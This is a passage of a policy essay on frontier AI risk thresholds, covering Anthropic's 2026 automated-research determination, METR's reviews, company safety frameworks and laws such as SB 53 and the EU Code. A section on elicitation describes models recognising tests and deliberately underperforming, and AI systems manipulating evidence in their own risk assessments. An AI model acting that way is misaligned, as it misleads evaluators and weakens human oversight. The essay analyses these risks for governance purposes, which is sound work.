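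Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that progress on methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on the compute available for experiments:

rate of progress on methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the growth of experiment compute doesn't speed up, tripling the rate of progress in methods takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of two to three for the required speedup in methods, which gives four to nine times the labour. The requirement rises over time because researchers use up the easy ideas first, and Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

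These figures depend heavily on the weights assumed for labour and compute. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, tripling the rate of progress would take about five times as much labour instead of nine. But under any reasonable weights, doubling researchers' productivity does not double the pace of progress, as Anthropic's policy also states. A survey in which staff report working twice as fast is therefore not evidence that the company has crossed the threshold.

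The acceleration route exists because substitution comes too late to serve as a warning. A company could be moving much faster than before while still needing many of its researchers. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic updated the threshold before its next report, in August.

### From the August report to the November determination

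Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but called AI a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two. METR, which read this version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate for that figure, but "about two" would have given readers a much better idea of how close the company was.

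METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

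METR published its own estimate the same day. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic had given it internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

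The benchmark part of this estimate uses AECI, a composite score that is Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI. METR's main analysis found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well.

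Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then rose at the old rate. When the unreleased models are included, a lasting increase in the rate is more likely. The estimate could still be too high, because Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later improvement look faster. The requirement to compare with the fastest sustained progress on record is a sensible protection against this error.

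METR also had to judge what caused the speedup. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. This attribution is the least certain part of the assessment, since Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

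With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the decision depends on the rule, as in the invented example. Under a proof rule, the company would treat the threshold as crossed only if the lower end were above 2, while under a rule-out rule, it could treat the threshold as uncrossed only if the upper end were below 2. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI's role be "plausible", but it does not specify how sure the company must be about the rate.

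In August, Anthropic had in effect applied the proof rule, even though it privately thought a doubling was plausible. Similar doubt had been enough to trigger the biology protections in 2025. The case for acting on doubt was at least as strong here, because the measures planned for this threshold are mostly security research, alignment testing, outside review and better records of AI development. These are far less disruptive than a halt and would be useful even if the threshold had not been crossed.

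Anthropic changed its position during the following weeks, mostly in documents for investors.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research faster by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | No current model designated as exceeding it |
| 2 November | First amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the definition |
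| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the 2 November wording. Zinner followed the later changes and found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the 10 November amendment, Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

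The system card and the second amendment are compatible, because the acceleration route concerns a trend rather than any single model. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. But the policy does not make clear which report triggers this requirement if the company crosses the threshold through expected progress while no existing model does. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications on 10 November and promised further reports.

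It makes sense to act on forecasts for an early warning, but forecasts in this field have a poor record. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The amendment does not specify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its timing, so nobody outside the company can later check whether the forecast was right. A company that relies on a forecast should publish at least a range and a date.

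Responses differed mainly over how late the determination was. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had concluded from it on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the company's policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

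### Tests that models outgrow

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails part of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not establish the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the model's misreading of subtle instructions, its poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended task, and a little further evidence from Anthropic.

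Once a model can do nearly everything on a test, evaluators cannot easily tell how fast models are improving, because small differences in score correspond to large differences in estimated ability. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, the newsletter Understanding AI observed that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

Harder tests solve the problem for a while. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new tasks and found that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate, models would reach the same success rate on tasks four times as long in a little over seven months. Each would take a person nearly three working weeks, so measuring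 human performance on them would be slow and expensive.

As outside evaluators run out of useful tests of their own, they depend more on the company for evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It ran only a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

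### Models that perform below their ability

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better instructions, tools, more compute or further training. If evaluators do this badly, their results will understate what the model can do. Outsiders are at a particular disadvantage. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies can run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public. Even if that figure is far too high, a test on an ordinary account may miss what a model can do inside the company. For their cyber threshold, Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the compute and the number of attempts in advance, which at least makes results comparable.

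A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse or behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both reduce the share of crossings that a test catches. In the invented example, suppose the test catches 40% of crossings instead of 80%. A pass then leaves a 24% chance that the model has crossed the threshold (0.18 ÷ 0.74), compared with 30% before the test. The evaluators have learned little, but the result looks the same as a pass on a test that catches 80%.

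Additional tests do not help much if the model recognises those as well. Evaluators need evidence that the model can't easily control, such as records of how it behaves in real work. At the threshold for automated research, AI systems may also produce much of the analysis in a risk assessment. Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. The August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review can catch mistakes in an argument, but it is weak evidence on whether Claude is trustworthy.

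### Measures that arrive late

METR dates the change in Anthropic's progress to about October 2025 and published its estimate thirteen months later. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because telling a new trend from a single good model requires several models to compare. In the policy's example, a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would have gained 81-fold instead of ninefold, and it would already be using the models that produced the evidence to develop their successors.

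Anthropic warned in its first prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the 2 November version, it added that this had already happened.

Leading indicators, such as how much work staff hand over to models, can give earlier warning but are less reliable. For the February risk report, Anthropic used an internal survey of how its staff used models. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

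METR's autumn assessment included a rougher measure, informal polls in which Anthropic staff's estimates of their speedup from the company's best internal model averaged roughly twelvefold. This is close to Cotra's estimate of the necessary speedup, but the match is weak support because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A company could learn more from such polls by asking the same questions every month and checking the answers against the progress of later models. It would then know how much earlier the polls show progress than benchmarks do, and how often the polls mislead.

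### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's three reviews of Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026 had different terms.

| METR's work | What METR used | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, and a few tests | Could review and edit the text |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
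| Assessment of acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of the October review and calls it relatively lightweight. In November METR saw far more and had sole control of its conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could indicate where the redactions affected its argument, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including the forecasts for future models, which matter most for judging the 10 November determination.

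Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

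METR's judgement is still valuable. It takes no payment for its assessments and was willing to contradict Anthropic's public account, although AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. But the public has to trust one organisation, whose team was not unanimous, and METR considered the evidence open to several interpretations.

### A judge with a stake in the answer

Two Anthropic co-founders, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (McCandlish), make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company will respond to it. The company was selling shares while it decided whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

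That stake could favour either answer. Crossing a safety threshold may lead to costly protections and attract regulators, which gives a company a reason to deny it. But investors may like an AI company whose own models double its pace of progress. A company also risks lawsuits if its prospectus omits an important risk, which may help explain why Anthropic disclosed the determination there first.

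Anthropic's policy provides some protection against biased decisions. The company must share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, receive the report after the executives approve it. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the company's argument relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create, so an ordinary decision that a model falls short of a threshold does not need their approval.

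Full external review would go further. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic and allows them to criticise the company's reasoning and redactions. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and can disagree with them.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A subpoena could settle what the company knew about its progress in 2026, but only after the fact. A regulator with a standing right to see such evidence in confidence could check the forecasts before the next decision, without revealing them to rival developers.

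## Combining the kinds in one framework

Few companies or governments rely on a single kind of threshold. The main argument for combining them is that each step takes more work than the one before, but applies to fewer models. A developer can count compute early and with little effort, and use it to choose which models to test. Capability tests take longer, but they show whether a model needs safeguards. Whether to release it then depends on the residual risk, which the developer has to judge from how well the safeguards work, who will have access and what defences an attacker would meet.

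Applying the thresholds in sequence saves effort, but a dangerous model gets through if any step misses it. Suppose a compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models, capability tests catch 80% of those, and the judgement of residual risk stops 90% of the models caught by both. Together they stop about 65% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65). The early steps should therefore err towards flagging harmless models, which only adds some testing. A framework also needs another way to pick up models that the compute threshold missed, such as a high score on a benchmark that is quick to run.

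### Capability first, then acceptance

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. An *enabling capability threshold* covers abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the company deployed the model without further safeguards. A model that crosses it may still be harmless in its planned setting, so the company usually responds by assessing the risk more closely and strengthening basic protections. The company then applies an *acceptable deployment threshold*, or an equivalent for further training, to decide whether the model is safe enough with its safeguards in place. This decision depends on the model's abilities, the expected effect of the safeguards and how well society could cope with an attack.

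Compute thresholds apply before both steps. The Forum treats Meta's outcome-based levels as acceptance thresholds because they depend on the planned deployment. A risk threshold that a company applies directly to a release would also serve as an acceptance threshold.

Assessing a model's capabilities separately from its residual risk has practical advantages. If someone finds a way round a filter, the company only has to reassess the residual risk, since the capabilities haven't changed. Good safeguards also can't hide a dangerous capability from the capability assessment, which matters if the weights are stolen, because thieves could remove the safeguards.

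Companies have worded their acceptance thresholds much more loosely than their capability thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires safeguards that "appropriately mitigate" it, for example by preventing malicious people from reliably drawing out the capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework isn't much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance for safeguards. The same objection applies to Amazon's wording. Under such wording, a company can define a dangerous capability precisely and still release the model with weak safeguards.

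### One model, several verdicts

The kinds of threshold can give very different results for the same model. For example, a hypothetical developer might use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that can break into a reasonably well-defended company network from start to finish without help. The developer plans to sell it only to vetted security firms, while a rival already sells an equally capable model to anyone.

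The harm figures come from the earlier cybercrime example. In that example, public access to a model this skilled added $200 million of harm a year, vetting cut that to $60 million, and the limit was $100 million.

| Threshold | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) or 10²⁶ (US states) | Not crossed, so neither rule flags the model |
| Capability | OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks | Crossed, so the model needs safeguards |
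| Outcome, Meta's 2025 wording | Would the model "uniquely enable" the attack? | No, because the rival's model exists |
| Outcome, Meta's 2026 wording | Could it substantially contribute? | Yes without safeguards, perhaps not with vetting |
| Risk, fixed baseline | Does it add more than $100 million a year? | No with vetting ($60 million), yes for a public release ($200 million) |
| Risk, moving baseline | The same, counting the rival's model as already there | No, close to zero even for a public release |

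A developer that wanted to drop the vetting and sell to everyone could cite the compute count, Meta's old wording and the moving baseline.

Once the developer has tested the model, the compute result should no longer affect the decision. Low compute is a reason to skip testing for dangerous capabilities, but here the developer has tested and found one. That finding should establish that the model needs safeguards, and the residual risk, measured against the fixed baseline, should determine whether the developer may release it.

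On those terms the developer may sell to vetted firms, provided that the vetting removes at least half of the $200 million. Theft of the weights could also break the limit. If thieves published them, the model would add about $300 million a year on the earlier assumptions. Let q be the chance of such a theft, and assume that it would happen at the start of the year. The expected added harm in millions of dollars is then

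60 × (1 − q) + 300 × q

which stays within 100 only if q is no more than 1 in 6. The developer can test its vetting by paying people to apply under false identities. It will have much weaker evidence about the chance of theft.

People who accept all these figures may still disagree about which verdict to follow, because they disagree about what a company is responsible for. If its duty is to prevent harm, the rival's model matters a great deal, since vetting prevents little while criminals can buy the same skill elsewhere. If its duty is to keep its own contribution within a limit, the rival is irrelevant, just as a driver can't excuse speeding because the car ahead is speeding too. The second duty is the better standard here, because every developer can point to some rival, and a company can limit its own contribution but can't control the total.

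Others distrust the risk estimate. The $60 million estimate depends on an assumed effect of vetting, and the company making the assumption wants to sell the model. Someone who expects such estimates to be too low will want the capability result to trigger a fixed set of safeguards that the company can't argue its way out of. This is safer for biological weapons, where one mistake could kill thousands and workable safeguards already exist. It has a bigger drawback for cyberattacks, because it could keep a useful tool from defenders.

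### How three companies arrange the parts

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every frontier model planned for release, and agents that are a large advance, even if only staff use them | New frontier models before their first release, and later versions with materially greater abilities | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly more risk than earlier models |
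| Capability thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and critical capability levels | Four, none of them for cyberattacks |
| Response to a crossing | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | An assessment of residual risk, with a safety case at critical levels | The company's planned measures, with stronger ones recommended for the whole industry |
| Basis for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The residual risk is acceptable | The benefits justify the risks |
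| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

None of the three uses a fixed compute threshold. Google comes closest, since it considers a model's size, along with its origin, the kinds of data it handles and its benchmark scores, when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment.

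The invented model would reach OpenAI's High threshold. Automated tests with preset warning scores would probably flag it, and the advisory group could then ask for slower tests by experts. Staff would write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the harm could happen, the evidence for each safeguard and the risk that remains. To justify releasing the model only to vetted users, they could argue that those users won't use it to cause severe harm, an argument OpenAI calls "trust-based access".

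The rival's model could affect OpenAI's decision in two ways. First, the clause described earlier lets the company publicly lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Second, OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other developers' models as a factor its advisory group considers in any review of safeguards, with no duty to announce anything. A rival's release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without outsiders knowing.

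Google DeepMind would first estimate whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. If it doesn't, the company would deem the risk acceptable, since it has no tracked level for cyberattacks. If it does, Google would consider how narrow the release is and what rivals offer. According to its framework, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of another is probably low. Google thus defines the dangerous capability against a fixed baseline but decides on release partly against a moving one, which gives up much of the protection the fixed baseline offers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also points out that the company doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when its internal teams disagree.

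The model would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. The company's risk reports must cover at least the dangers in its table of thresholds. Cyberattacks are not in the table, though the company can choose to analyse them. For the dangers it covers, Anthropic must assess the remaining risk whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. In this respect its scheme is stricter than Google's, under which assessment stops if the result is below the threshold.

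### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework tied each capability threshold to a required set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that crossed the weapons threshold had to have ASL-3 protections. If the company couldn't provide the required protections in time, it was to pause. Anthropic described the May 2025 version as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

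On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to produce a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

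Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the scheme. It kept capability thresholds but attached two lists to each one. The first list covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is often much more demanding. Anthropic also sets public goals for its safety work in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades itself on them but doesn't treat them as binding.

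Anthropic now bases its main decisions on risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each danger, the company assesses the *absolute risk*, the full risk that remains after safeguards, without subtracting what rivals' models already make possible. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic has to add a marginal analysis only if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors. It must then compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

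This order lets readers see how much danger Anthropic is accepting before they read its justification, because the company promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution to the total is small. But Anthropic can report that the risk is high and still proceed, whereas under its old policy the same finding was supposed to lead to a pause.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

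In a post published with the new version, Anthropic argued that the old policy had partly succeeded. It had pushed the company to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but that mostly hadn't happened.

The company blamed a "zone of ambiguity" for part of the failure. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. This uncertain evidence did little to persuade anyone else to act, and governments had meanwhile turned towards economic growth and competition.

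The other problem was that the higher safety levels would have been hard to meet. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which judged that its highest security level, designed to stop priority operations by the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace.

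Ambiguous results are the weakest of these reasons for giving up fixed requirements. They explain why a threshold might not convince a government, but Anthropic had already acted on an ambiguous result when it switched on its biology protections. Weighing benefits against risks also takes more judgement than deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The cost of the next set of safeguards is a much better reason, because a company can't keep a promise to use safeguards it can't implement.

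### Qualified support and broken promises

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund cautiously support the new policy, though they report that their first reaction was "rather negative". Both work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, but write for themselves. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise to pause and honoured it, which in the company's view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used an escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, which is the option they prefer.

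The escape clause matters to the dispute over what Anthropic had promised. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the old commitments were conditional all along. But the default has changed from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match them, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

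Critics regard this as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer on if-then commitments made the case for such policies, led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter on the post recalled Anthropic employees explicitly calling the policy a commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

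The critics have the better case on what readers were entitled to believe. Anthropic put the promise in the summary and the exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so the old text may not have protected anyone. Still, breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Williams and Freund don't expect the same reaction to a report that admits to an unacceptable risk.

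They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own work. They suggest promises Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to. It still has a narrower commitment to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions apply.

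The practical effect is clearest at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own list for that threshold includes ambitious security research and comprehensive records of AI development, but security strong enough to resist theft by most states appears only in the industry-wide list.

### How laws combine the kinds

Legislators also use several kinds of threshold, but they mostly leave developers to write the capability thresholds. In California, training compute determines which models SB 53 covers, and revenue determines which of their developers must publish a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this requirement applies to about five to eight companies. The legislature defined catastrophes by deaths and property damage. Each company chooses the capabilities that would signal such a risk, and the law requires it to follow what it has published.

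Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break.

New York's RAISE Act combines compute with published safety protocols in much the same way. According to Captain Compliance's *California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act Mark the New Frontier*, legislators amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Besides helping with enforcement, these reports can show whether earlier judgements of residual risk were too optimistic.

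The European Union's approach comes closest to the Forum's two steps. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. Developers can then follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a developer defines measurable risk tiers, mainly by capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

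METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the Code. It covers the steps from identifying and analysing risks to deciding whether to accept them, and includes an estimate of when the company will reach higher tiers. That estimate gives a regulator time to prepare, much as a compute count does before training. But the Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow the same steps and release models with very different residual risks.

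### OpenAI's second framework

These laws have led some companies to publish a second document. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The company says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new framework serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

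OpenAI's own definitions differ from the legal ones. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework also doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025 because persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm, but the Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk for signatories to assess. The *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

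The cyber thresholds are nearly the same in both documents. Tier 2 closely follows the wording of High, and Tier 3 that of Critical. The financial harm in the legal definition is at least a hundred times smaller, yet OpenAI did not lower the capability thresholds to match. The smaller figure might instead affect how much residual risk the company later decides to accept. If it does not, the similar thresholds suggest that OpenAI did not derive them from its definition of harm.

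Using a separate document may also limit what a regulator can enforce. California holds companies to the frameworks they publish under its law, and the one OpenAI has chosen for that purpose contains no equivalent of its promise to halt development at Critical. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for keeping the documents separate. The legal position may also be less clear than this suggests, because OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices.

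Anthropic had already published its own compliance framework for SB 53. Google has kept a single document. The GovAI researcher who assessed version 3.1 tentatively welcomed this, having seen no need to separate legal compliance from voluntary promises. Separate documents let companies make ambitious voluntary promises with less legal risk, but readers must then work out which promises a court could enforce. For an important promise, such as a halt, that drawback outweighs the benefit.

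### Choosing the measure that passes

A developer with several measures, such as the invented developer, could rely on whichever measure its model passes. Existing frameworks leave room for this. For example, Google's framework allows it to treat the security of a model's weights as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, even when that falls short of the level Google recommends.

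The trouble comes from letting a favourable result on one measure cancel an unfavourable one on another. Going back to a single measure would not help much. Nobody would have examined the hypothetical model under a compute threshold alone, and a capability threshold that barred release would have kept even vetted defenders from using it.

The Forum suggests a common floor as one remedy, with developers committing to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and sharing enough information for others to check. This would stop a company from falling below its peers, but if they all have weak safeguards, the floor is low too. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival has the same flaw, since a company can keep such a promise by being only slightly better than the worst. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective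 safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Commitments of that kind would raise the floor over time, though only as fast as the most careful company improves its safeguards.

Companies could also state in advance which measure takes precedence. For the invented model, the rules might read as follows:

- A compute count below the threshold is never evidence that a model is safe.
- A model that crosses a capability threshold keeps its safeguards whatever rivals offer.
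- Residual risk against a fixed baseline decides release.
- The company may cite marginal risk only in public, with its board's approval, and after publishing the absolute risk.

Anthropic's current policy already contains much of the last rule. Requiring approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes the lenient measure harder to use, which is sensible when a company has a commercial reason to prefer it. Precedence rules would be less flexible than the present frameworks, and a company might sometimes have to withhold a model that would have done little harm. These drawbacks are worth accepting given the scale of the dangers the frameworks address.

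Even strict rules of precedence can't stop a company from underestimating the residual risk, so someone outside has to check the estimate. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that in May 2026 the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for a bill that would require independent safety audits from 2028. A proposed federal framework would instead have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the centre could not block a deployment, and that developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre had too few staff to meet its deadlines, developers could wait for them to pass and then release models it had not finished evaluating.
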